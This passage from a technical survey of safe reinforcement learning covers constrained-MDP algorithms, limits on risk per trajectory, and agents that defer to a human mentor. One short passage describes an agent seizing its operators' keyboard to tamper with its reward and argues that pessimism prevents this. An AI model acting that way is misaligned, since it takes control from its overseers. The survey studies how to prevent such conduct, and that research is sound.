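Σ q(s', a) = p(s') + Σ q(s, a) × P(s' | s, a),

with no q(s, a) below zero. Here r is the reward, c is the cost, p(s') is the probability of starting in s', and P gives the transition probabilities. The last equation makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters it. Everything is linear in q, so standard software can solve the program quickly. In each state, the agent then chooses actions in proportion to their frequencies.

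One of Bura and colleagues' test environments has three states in a circle and episodes of six steps. At each step the agent either moves to the next state, at no cost, or stays where it is. Staying in state 1, 2 or 3 earns a reward of 1, 2 or 3 respectively and incurs a cost of 1. (The paper treats these rewards as losses to minimise, but then the agent would never stay and the budget would have no effect.) With a budget of 3, the best policy goes to state 3 and stays three times, for a reward of 9. Staying once in every episode would exceed a budget of 0.6, so with that budget the agent stays once with probability 0.6. Its expected cost is then 0.6, although each episode has a cost of either 0 or 1.

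### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, so its first policies may exceed the budget. Primal-dual methods set a penalty per unit of harm, raising it when measured harm is over the budget and lowering it when harm is under. Achiam and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee only that the final policy stays within the budget, after the penalty has settled. In one of their simulations, harm stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update. Harm then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. In simpler tasks, a very high starting penalty kept harm within the budget but could greatly reduce the reward.

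Their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes a new price at every update and allows only small changes in the policy. It uses data from the old policy to predict the cost of the new one. If the old policy is within the budget and the estimates are exact, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2η) × γε/(1 − γ)².

Here η is the permitted size of the change, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count less. ε is the largest change in expected total cost, over all starting states, from taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the old one.

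This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140, although an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100. CPO did much better in simulation, keeping neural-network policies close to the limit throughout training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classes it among the algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. That seems harsh given the simulation results, but fair as a description of what a user can rely on.

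### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that keeps the expected cost within the budget d in every episode. It needs a known safe baseline policy with an expected cost b strictly below d. The difference d − b is the baseline's slack. The algorithm assumes finitely many states and actions and episodes of equal length, but the transition probabilities, rewards and costs may be unknown.

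Before each episode, OptPess-LP does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes. Each state and action has an uncertainty margin, which shrinks as 1/√n after n visits.
2. It adds a multiple of the margin to each estimated reward, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions.
3. It adds another multiple to each estimated cost, large enough to cover errors in the transition probabilities as well.
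4. It computes the baseline's cost from these pessimistic estimates. If the result is not below the midpoint between b and d, it plays the baseline.
5. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

The baseline can fail this test even though the user knows it is safe, because the test relies on the agent's own estimates. As a simplified example, suppose that the margin on the baseline's total cost is 2/√n after n episodes, and that the baseline passes once the margin is no larger than its slack. A baseline with a slack of 0.4 then passes after 25 episodes, while one with a slack of 0.1 needs 400, because the required number of episodes grows as 1/slack². This phase always ends, unlike the turn-off loop in a cautious controller, because playing the baseline provides the data needed to certify it.

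Once the baseline passes with room to spare, so do infinitely many policies that differ slightly from it. The best safe policy may still fail because its costs are too uncertain. OptPess-LP compensates with a large reward bonus, which grows as the slack shrinks. This bonus keeps the chosen policy's optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of the best safe policy. If the chosen policy earns less than this, the estimates must have been wrong somewhere along its path, and the new data help to correct them.

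The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total expected reward that the agent loses by not playing the best safe policy from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP plays is within the budget in expectation, and for a slack of at most 1 the regret after K episodes is of order

H³ × √(S³AK)/slack + H⁵S³A/slack².

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The expression leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term grows as √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average loss per episode. The second term covers the time spent on the baseline and does not grow with K, apart from logarithms.

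### DOPE and the time spent on the baseline

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the baseline for very long periods. Like OptPess-LP, their own algorithm, DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and a penalty to uncertain costs, but it also plans with whichever plausible transition probabilities give the best result. This could make a dangerous policy look safe, so they set the cost penalty high enough to offset the largest error that the favourable probabilities could cause.

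DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, again proportional to 1/slack², and then switches to its own policies. It makes much the same assumptions as OptPess-LP, including a baseline of known cost. With high probability, every policy it plays is within the budget, and its regret is of order

S × H³ × √(AK)/slack,

which is smaller than the leading term for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S.

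They compared the algorithms on the circle of three states and on a simulated media player. The player could download through a fast or a slow service and had to avoid running out of data. It could use the fast service for no more than half of the steps on average. The baselines used only a fifth of each budget. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the budget, and DOPE had much lower regret. An algorithm without pessimistic costs learned fastest on the media player but went well over the budget. Baselines that used more of the budget reduced DOPE's regret somewhat, presumably because they also earned more reward.

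Bura and colleagues credit the double optimism for the difference, but tighter confidence bounds may explain much of it. For the circle with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, and assuming for simplicity that the baseline always follows the same path, the formula for OptPess-LP gives a baseline phase of about 220,000 episodes, and DOPE's gives about 7,000. Neither figure depends on how the algorithm treats rewards. DOPE's margins also account for how variable each transition is, so they shrink quickly when an action always has the same result.

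A later variant, DOPE+, tightens the margins further. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) proves that this lowers the leading term of the regret bound by a factor of √H and reports lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 simulated episodes.

### Slack as room to probe

A long baseline phase isn't strictly necessary, because an agent can mix the baseline with a policy it hasn't tested. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, do this in an algorithm called S-OPS. In each episode, it picks a promising policy that might satisfy the constraint and computes a pessimistic bound w on its expected cost. If w is above the budget, S-OPS plays the new policy with probability

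(d − b)/(w − b)

and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost of the episode is then at most d.

Suppose the baseline costs 0.6, the budget is 1 and the worst possible cost is 5. The agent knows nothing about the new policy, so w is 5, and it may play the policy in 0.4/4.4, or about 9 per cent, of episodes. As the data lower w, this share rises. The table compares this baseline with one that costs 0.9.

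| Bound on the new policy's cost | Share of episodes, baseline cost 0.6 (%) | Share of episodes, baseline cost 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 or less | 100 | 100 |

The share stays above zero as long as the baseline's expected harm is below the budget and the worst possible harm is finite. The new policy also doesn't have to resemble anything the agent has tried, so an agent that mixes policies can test ones on the far side of a gap in the safe set, while SafeOpt can get stuck at the gap.

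A single episode may still go badly. S-OPS decides which policy to play before the episode begins, and if it picks the new one, the episode's expected cost may be 5. In a thousand episodes with w at 5, this would happen about 90 times.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out how much the slack matters. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by looking for a better baseline. It makes an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest slack that any policy could have, and tests candidates by mixing them with the original baseline. It stops when some policy's pessimistic slack is at least half the estimate, and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the new baseline. With high probability, every episode stays within the budget in expectation. As a function of the number of episodes K and the two amounts of slack, the regret is of order

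√K/ρ + 1/(slack × ρ).

S-OPS alone has a proven bound of order √K/slack. With a slack of 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the bound is about 11,000 for MA-OPS and 100,000 for S-OPS, leaving out constants. Both bounds hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

No algorithm that stays within the budget in every episode can improve on the MA-OPS bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi's proof includes a case where the agent has two promising actions and doesn't know which one is safe. Until it finds out, it can try them in only a fraction of episodes proportional to slack/ρ without exceeding the budget. Each trial gives information proportional to ρ², so the information per episode is proportional to slack × ρ. An agent with half the slack therefore needs about twice as many episodes to learn which action is safe.

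All of this requires a known baseline policy. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can satisfy the constraint in every episode and still learn to act well, even in problems with only one state. They think the requirement is usually easy to meet because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Doing nothing may be safe when bidding in online auctions, but it isn't safe when flying a helicopter.

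If the user knows that some policy has slack but not which one, the agent has to break the constraint at first. Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for this case. Its total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but in that total, episodes under the budget cancel episodes over it. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash, and give an algorithm that limits the total without such cancellation.

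### Continuous systems

OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS all keep a table of visits, which is impossible when there are infinitely many states. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, instead uses a Gaussian process to model how the system moves. It draws many complete models from the process before learning starts, then adjusts each one to fit the current confidence bounds as data arrive. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is below the budget by a certain margin in every model. An accepted policy is safe if at least one model is close enough to the truth.

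SBSRL must also choose policies that pass through enough uncertainty to be informative. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. Learning ends when no certified policy meets the requirement. With high probability, SBSRL's policy is then close to the best one it could have reached through a continuous series of safe changes.

The proof needs a norm bound, at least one policy that has slack under every model the prior allows, and a very large number of sampled models. With four state variables, a norm bound of 3 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, part of the formula alone requires about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but say that far fewer are enough in practice. They tested a neural-network version on a real remote-controlled car driving around a stack of tyres, and measured harm as the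 kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the average prediction caused more harm.

An agent can also track the cost it has incurred during an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that does this. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the baseline. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the baseline. For example, if the budget is 1 and the estimate for the next action is 0.6, an agent that has incurred a cost of 0.3 may take the action, but one that has incurred 0.5 may not. The agent can therefore take more risk in an episode where it has incurred little cost so far.

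SOOPER trains the agent in a learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would collect from there, so it learns to avoid the switch when it can do better safely. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and its average regret per episode falls towards zero. They assume that from every state, the baseline's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong assumption, because exploration may take the agent to states that the baseline would never visit. In five runs on a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward without exceeding the budget.

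### A limit on every trajectory

*SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Stradi and colleagues' objection that safe episodes can cancel out crashes also applies to S-OPS, where the baseline's low cost offsets the dangerous policy's high cost. The only difference is that S-OPS averages over a random choice within one episode instead of over successive episodes.

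Suppose one episode in a thousand causes 500 units of harm and the rest cause none. The expected harm is 0.5 units per episode, which is within a budget of 1. This may be acceptable if the harm is lost money, but not if 500 units stand for a death, because the agent would meet the budget while causing a death in one of every thousand episodes. Researchers have replaced expected harm with several stricter measures.

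One approach is to consider only the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes constraints on the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of a chosen worst fraction of episodes. In the example, the worst 1 per cent of episodes cost 50 on average, far over the budget. *SteinGate* instead applies a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, and the user can choose a function that gives extra weight to very high costs.

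The constraint can also apply to the whole trajectory, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the system must stay in a safe set for an entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A small enough budget for expected cost guarantees this. If every step outside the set has a cost of 1 and the expected total is at most 0.01, the chance of ever leaving the set is at most 1 per cent. But a policy can meet that 1 per cent limit and still exceed the budget. If it leaves the set in 0.5 per cent of episodes, for 100 steps each time, its expected cost is 0.5.

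The strictest versions allow no exceptions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which an episode's total cost must stay under the limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training, and considers similar limits on each state and each step. Wendl and colleagues object that the 2023 paper's algorithm relies on an emergency stop available in any state, which few physical systems have.

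Stricter limits allow less exploration. Suppose the baseline policy never leaves the safe set and the user accepts a 1 per cent chance of leaving it per episode. If an untested policy might leave the set every time it runs, mixing it with the baseline allows it to run in at most 1 per cent of episodes. If the user accepts no chance of leaving, the untested policy can never run.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for this limit on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and sets the budget for expected cost to zero. Since costs can't be negative, the agent must then avoid all harm with probability 1. But the guarantees of OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS no longer apply, because they need a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero. *SB-TRPO* avoids this problem by applying the limit only to the finished policy. It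 assumes that training happens in a simulator or another controlled environment, where violations do no harm.

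## Assuming the worst and asking for help

The methods described so far start from some knowledge of what is safe, such as a seed set, a baseline policy or a limit on how quickly conditions change from one state to the next. In an open environment, the agent may never see the same state twice, and its designers may be unable to list what could go wrong. Some researchers argue that an agent can learn safely in such an environment only if it has a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. In the strictest version of this approach, the agent also assumes the worst about how its whole environment works.

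### An agent that has to try everything

The argument starts from an impossibility result. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that cannot start over, in an environment whose responses may depend on everything that has happened so far. They assume only that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with later rewards weighted less.

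An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value approaches with probability 1 the best value attainable from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard automatically, because nothing better is attainable from there.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that in the true environment the value never approaches 1, which is the value of maximum reward forever. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if there is no recognisable, endlessly recurring situation in which some fixed course of action would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for having lost even the ability to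 destroy itself.

For the proof, suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Its observations are equally compatible with an environment in which the eleventh try brings maximum reward forever. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later try. If each try has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this falls below 1 per cent after 459 tries. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

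This result does not apply to the safe explorers in earlier sections, because they do not aim for optimality in every environment. SafeOpt looks only for the best option in its reachable set. The result may also not apply to a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward, because such an agent can stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, action 0 always earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, with a 50 per cent prior chance that this time never comes. Each reward counts 10 per cent less for every step of delay. Trying action 1 at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, a plan that includes another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 would have started earning 1 at step 150, the agent earns half of what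 it could from then on.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose that the mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximises expected reward under its belief. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by watching. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

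In tests, Mentee moved around a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and deferred to it in about 7 per cent of steps. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

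Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

### The worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this problem by making the agent pessimistic about entire world models. A world model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history. The agent ranks its models by their probability given the data, and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose probabilities sum to more than β. (This β is unrelated to the multiplier in SafeOpt's bounds.) It then picks the policy whose lowest value across the kept models is highest.

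In an invented example, the agent has three models and can either follow a familiar routine or try something new.

| Model | Share of belief | Value of the routine | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps A and B. The new action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent keeps all three models. The new action's lowest value is then 0, so the agent stays with the routine. An agent that averaged over the models would value the new action at about 0.87 and take it.

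To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world, and compares it with Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It also draws a positive random number Z, for instance between 0 and 2. It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

With Y = 0.6 and X = 0.8, it defers with probability 0.1.

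Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. With probability 1, the agent's value then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a "doomed twin" of the true environment, which is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, the twin predicts everything exactly as well as the truth does, so no data can rule it out. If the twin is among the models the agent keeps, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else, or defers if every policy has a value of zero. The probability that the agent is never the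 first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's prior belief in the twin.

The designers don't have to know what E is, although a computer must be able to recognise it within the time and memory limits that define the set of models. But w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action for an initial period, which would concentrate the agent's belief on fewer models and raise w.

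The proof also applies to beneficial events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause an epidemic or to cure a disease. It can still outperform its mentor by familiar means. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its own rewards. Suppose operators reward an agent for good work by typing in a number. The agent can't tell whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or just the number. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. The pessimistic agent evaluates this experiment using the model in which satisfaction is the reward, so it leaves the keyboard alone.

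### Successors

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from a simpler agent, which averages over its models in the ordinary way. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and may have a lot to lose. With L = 100, for example, a 1 per cent chance of −100 forever outweighs a 99 per cent chance of perfect rewards.

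A mentor takes the next step whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. A randomly chosen mentor also takes over for a while at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to trigger any event that a short enough program can recognise.

They also give a rate of convergence, which the 2020 paper lacks. At all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor would, ignoring mentors it almost never selects. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as competitive if no mentor could get out either. The agent therefore depends on the safety theorem to keep it out of traps.

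*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to the mentor's policy instead. The agent receives a penalty for departing from a learned imitation of the mentor. If the imitation is pessimistic, the agent avoids anything the mentor might never do, whereas with an ordinary imitation it avoids only what it knows the mentor would never do. Pessimism sometimes leaves no acceptable action, in which case the agent should be allowed to refuse to act.

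### Pessimism without new information

Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about a pessimistic agent without a mentor, but their definitions determine much of what it would do. At first, a very pessimistic agent may keep a doomed twin for every available action. All its policies then have a pessimistic value of zero, so the rule cannot rank them and gives no protection. If some routine has a positive pessimistic value, the agent follows it and learns more about it. In the example with three models, the routine earns the same in all of them, so model C keeps its 3 per cent share and the agent never tries the new action, even if model A is correct and the action would earn 50 per cent more.

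This drawback doesn't arise in offline learning, the setting of *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), where the agent has to choose a policy using a fixed set of recorded data. Pessimism limits the agent's loss there. Suppose that each policy's true value is within w of its estimate, where w varies between policies. The pessimistic agent picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus w. That policy is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best policy's w, however large w is for the other policies. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate lacks this guarantee, because a poorly measured policy can have a high estimate by luck.

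Now suppose that policy A is worth between 0.65 and 0.75 and policy B between 0.5 and 1. Offline, choosing A is reasonable, and choosing B would bring no data that the agent could use. An agent that keeps learning and always follows the same rule also chooses A, but then it only gathers data about A and never learns what B is worth. If B is really worth 0.9 and A 0.7, the agent loses 0.2 at every step.

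Cohen and Hutter make a related criticism of earlier methods that plan for the worst case within known error margins. Those methods need approximate transition probabilities for every state. To get them, someone must already have observed the failures that the agent is supposed to avoid.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the world models with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent sees an input of n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Xie and colleagues trained an agent to ask for help once it was stuck, but this agent has to ask before anything goes wrong.

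Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, a probability the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps, and the regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

Under the "local generalization" assumption, if the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x', its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x'.

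This is not enough by itself. If the agent asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, so catastrophe becomes almost certain even when the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, and has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025, so its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

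The agent can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It chooses a policy according to these weights. Before taking that policy's action, it finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended the same action, and if that input is too far away, it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance limit keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

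*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible and the agent also has to earn reward. The paper illustrates the need for help with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no agent can be sure of choosing correctly.

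Plaut and colleagues measure regret more strictly than Ebtekar and Cohen. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward at every later step. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the hidden probabilities, so the earlier guarantee holds for every possible definition of catastrophe at once. They use this to show that the agent visits much the same states as the mentor would, and so receives nearly as much reward. The lost reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

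Both exponents for the number of questions are below 1, so the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but this can take an extremely long time. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks a question when T is a million, calculated from the powers of T alone.

| Numbers per input (n) | 2024 algorithm (%) | 2025 algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 72 | 53 |

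When each input has ten numbers, the newer algorithm's share takes 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues describe the rates as barely sublinear for large n and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions, since their agent otherwise learns only by asking.

### How much depends on the mentor

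Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also relies on its mentors for a long time. With their theorem's settings, and with rewards discounted by 1 per cent for each step of delay, random takeovers would still take up about 70 per cent of the agent's time after a million steps and 26 per cent after a billion. A practical version might need fewer takeovers, but a human mentor would have to be available throughout.

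The mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never carry out some complicated, disastrous sequence of actions, yet fail to notice when an agent begins one. A supervisor whose only role is to watch and intervene would then not know to step in.

A mentor's mistake can have lasting effects, though. If the mentor does something harmful and the rewards continue, the agent can rule out the model in which that event ends them, so the safety theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps and almost no chance of getting through 100,000. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost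 always safe.

The agent must also recognise when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 and 3.1 millimetre spots on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the two spots must be far apart on the agent's measure of similarity. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

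Even a perfect detector would show only that a situation is new to the agent, and it may be new to the mentor too. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor can't decline to answer, so the agent may copy a guess and reuse it in similar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors, but when the agent's expected value drops too low, any of them may take over, whether or not they know the situation.

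Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For instance, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. The agent in their current model can't learn this way because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

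## Do safe explorers trade caution against learning as dual controllers do?

Safe explorers and cautious controllers both hold back because their models are uncertain, while a dual controller also weighs what it could learn by acting. One view is that safe exploration simply restates this trade-off. It draws support from *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024), which equates Feldbaum's mix of regulating and experimenting with what reinforcement learning researchers call exploration and exploitation. The other view is that certified safety is new. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that dual control methods do not generally consider safety constraints.

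### A hard limit on the scalar system

The scalar system makes it possible to compare the two kinds of caution directly. As before, let x = 1, a = 1, m = 0.5, s² = 25 and Q = 1. Suppose that the agent must keep the state within a distance c of zero and allows for two standard deviations of error in the effect of its push. Its rule is then

|x + mu| + 2s|u| ≤ c.

This comparison doesn't come from any of the sources, and the rule leaves the noise out of the constraint.

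With c = 3, the largest safe action is about −0.21. It cuts the variance from 25 to about 11.9, whereas the cautious controller's push of −0.02 cuts it only to 24.76. If x and m stay fixed, four pushes at the limit reduce the variance to about 1, while the cautious controller needs more than a hundred steps to do the same. The table gives the size of each push and the share of the variance it removes.

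| Variance s² | Largest safe push | Variance removed (%) | Cautious push | Variance removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 64 | 0.40 | 14 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 53 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 51 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Both pushes shrink as uncertainty grows. For large s, the largest safe push is roughly proportional to 1/s and the cautious push to 1/s². The share of the variance that a push removes depends on the product s|u|. For the largest safe push, this product stays close to 1, so the push removes about half of the variance however uncertain the agent is.

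A hard limit therefore lets the agent probe without penalty as long as it stays within the limit, whereas the cautious controller's s²u² term penalizes every unit of action.

But the agent must still choose to push as far as the limit allows. With the limit c = 3 added, the cautious controller would still push by only 0.02, less than a tenth of what the limit permits. Pushing to the limit also has a drawback, since it raises the expected squared state after the step from 1.99 to 2.91. With only two steps left, the agent's best action is still −0.10.

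With c = 1, no push is allowed, because the state is already at the limit and the agent can't rule out that a push would make things worse. A push would become safe only if s were 0.25 or less, but s stays at 5 unless the agent pushes. This agent therefore learns nothing, while the cautious controller learns slowly.

Noise also reduces the largest push that is safe. With noise, the push of −0.21 would take the state outside the limit of 3 about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for no push. If the rule left room for two standard deviations of noise, the largest safe push would be 0.02, about the same as the cautious push. The limit would have to be about 3.8 to allow a push of 0.21.

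### How uncertainty restricts each method

The safe explorers all pass the first test because they restrict their actions as uncertainty grows, though most do so by ruling out options rather than by acting more weakly. If SafeOpt becomes less certain about an untested option, the option's lower bound falls and it becomes harder to certify as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover gives up routes from which it may be unable to return, OptPess-LP keeps using its baseline policy, and a pessimistic agent stays with its routine.

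S-OPS comes closest to the gradual caution of the scalar formula, because it plays a new policy less often when the policy's possible cost is higher, but never rules that policy out.

Uncertainty can only weaken the action in the cautious controller's formula, but it can also make a safe explorer more willing to act. Once SafeOpt has certified an option as safe, a wide confidence interval is a reason to measure it. Many of the other methods are similarly pessimistic in deciding which options to permit and optimistic in choosing among them.

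### Getting stuck inside the safe set

Sui and colleagues tested what happens when an agent could probe to learn which options are safe but doesn't. SAFE-UCB certifies options as SafeOpt does but always tries the one with the highest upper bound, so it doesn't look for expanders. On the random test functions, it ended further from the best reachable option on average than SafeOpt did.

In the runs where SAFE-UCB got stuck, some options at the edge of the safe set were only slightly better than the threshold. SAFE-UCB did not measure these options because their values were too low, so it learned nothing about the options beyond them.

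In the earlier example with options A to E, B is worth at least 2.0 and D at most 1.5, so SAFE-UCB never measures D as long as these bounds hold, even though D is the only option that could certify E. SAFE-UCB does seek some information, because a high upper bound can come from uncertainty, but only to find the best certified option.

The difference was much smaller on recorded data. In the film and spinal stimulation tests, the two methods chose options with very similar average values, and SafeOpt explored only slightly more films.

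Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, help to explain when deliberate expansion matters. One of the methods they tested looks for the best option within the certified set without trying to expand it. They ran it for 100 rounds on each of 50 random problems. It did about as well as SafeOpt when a single function measured both performance and safety, but very poorly when separate, independent functions measured them.

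With a single function, the edge of the safe set often looks like a good place to find the best option, so searching for it expands the set by accident. Bar-Shalom and Tse's cautious rule likewise did well only when ordinary actions happened to be informative.

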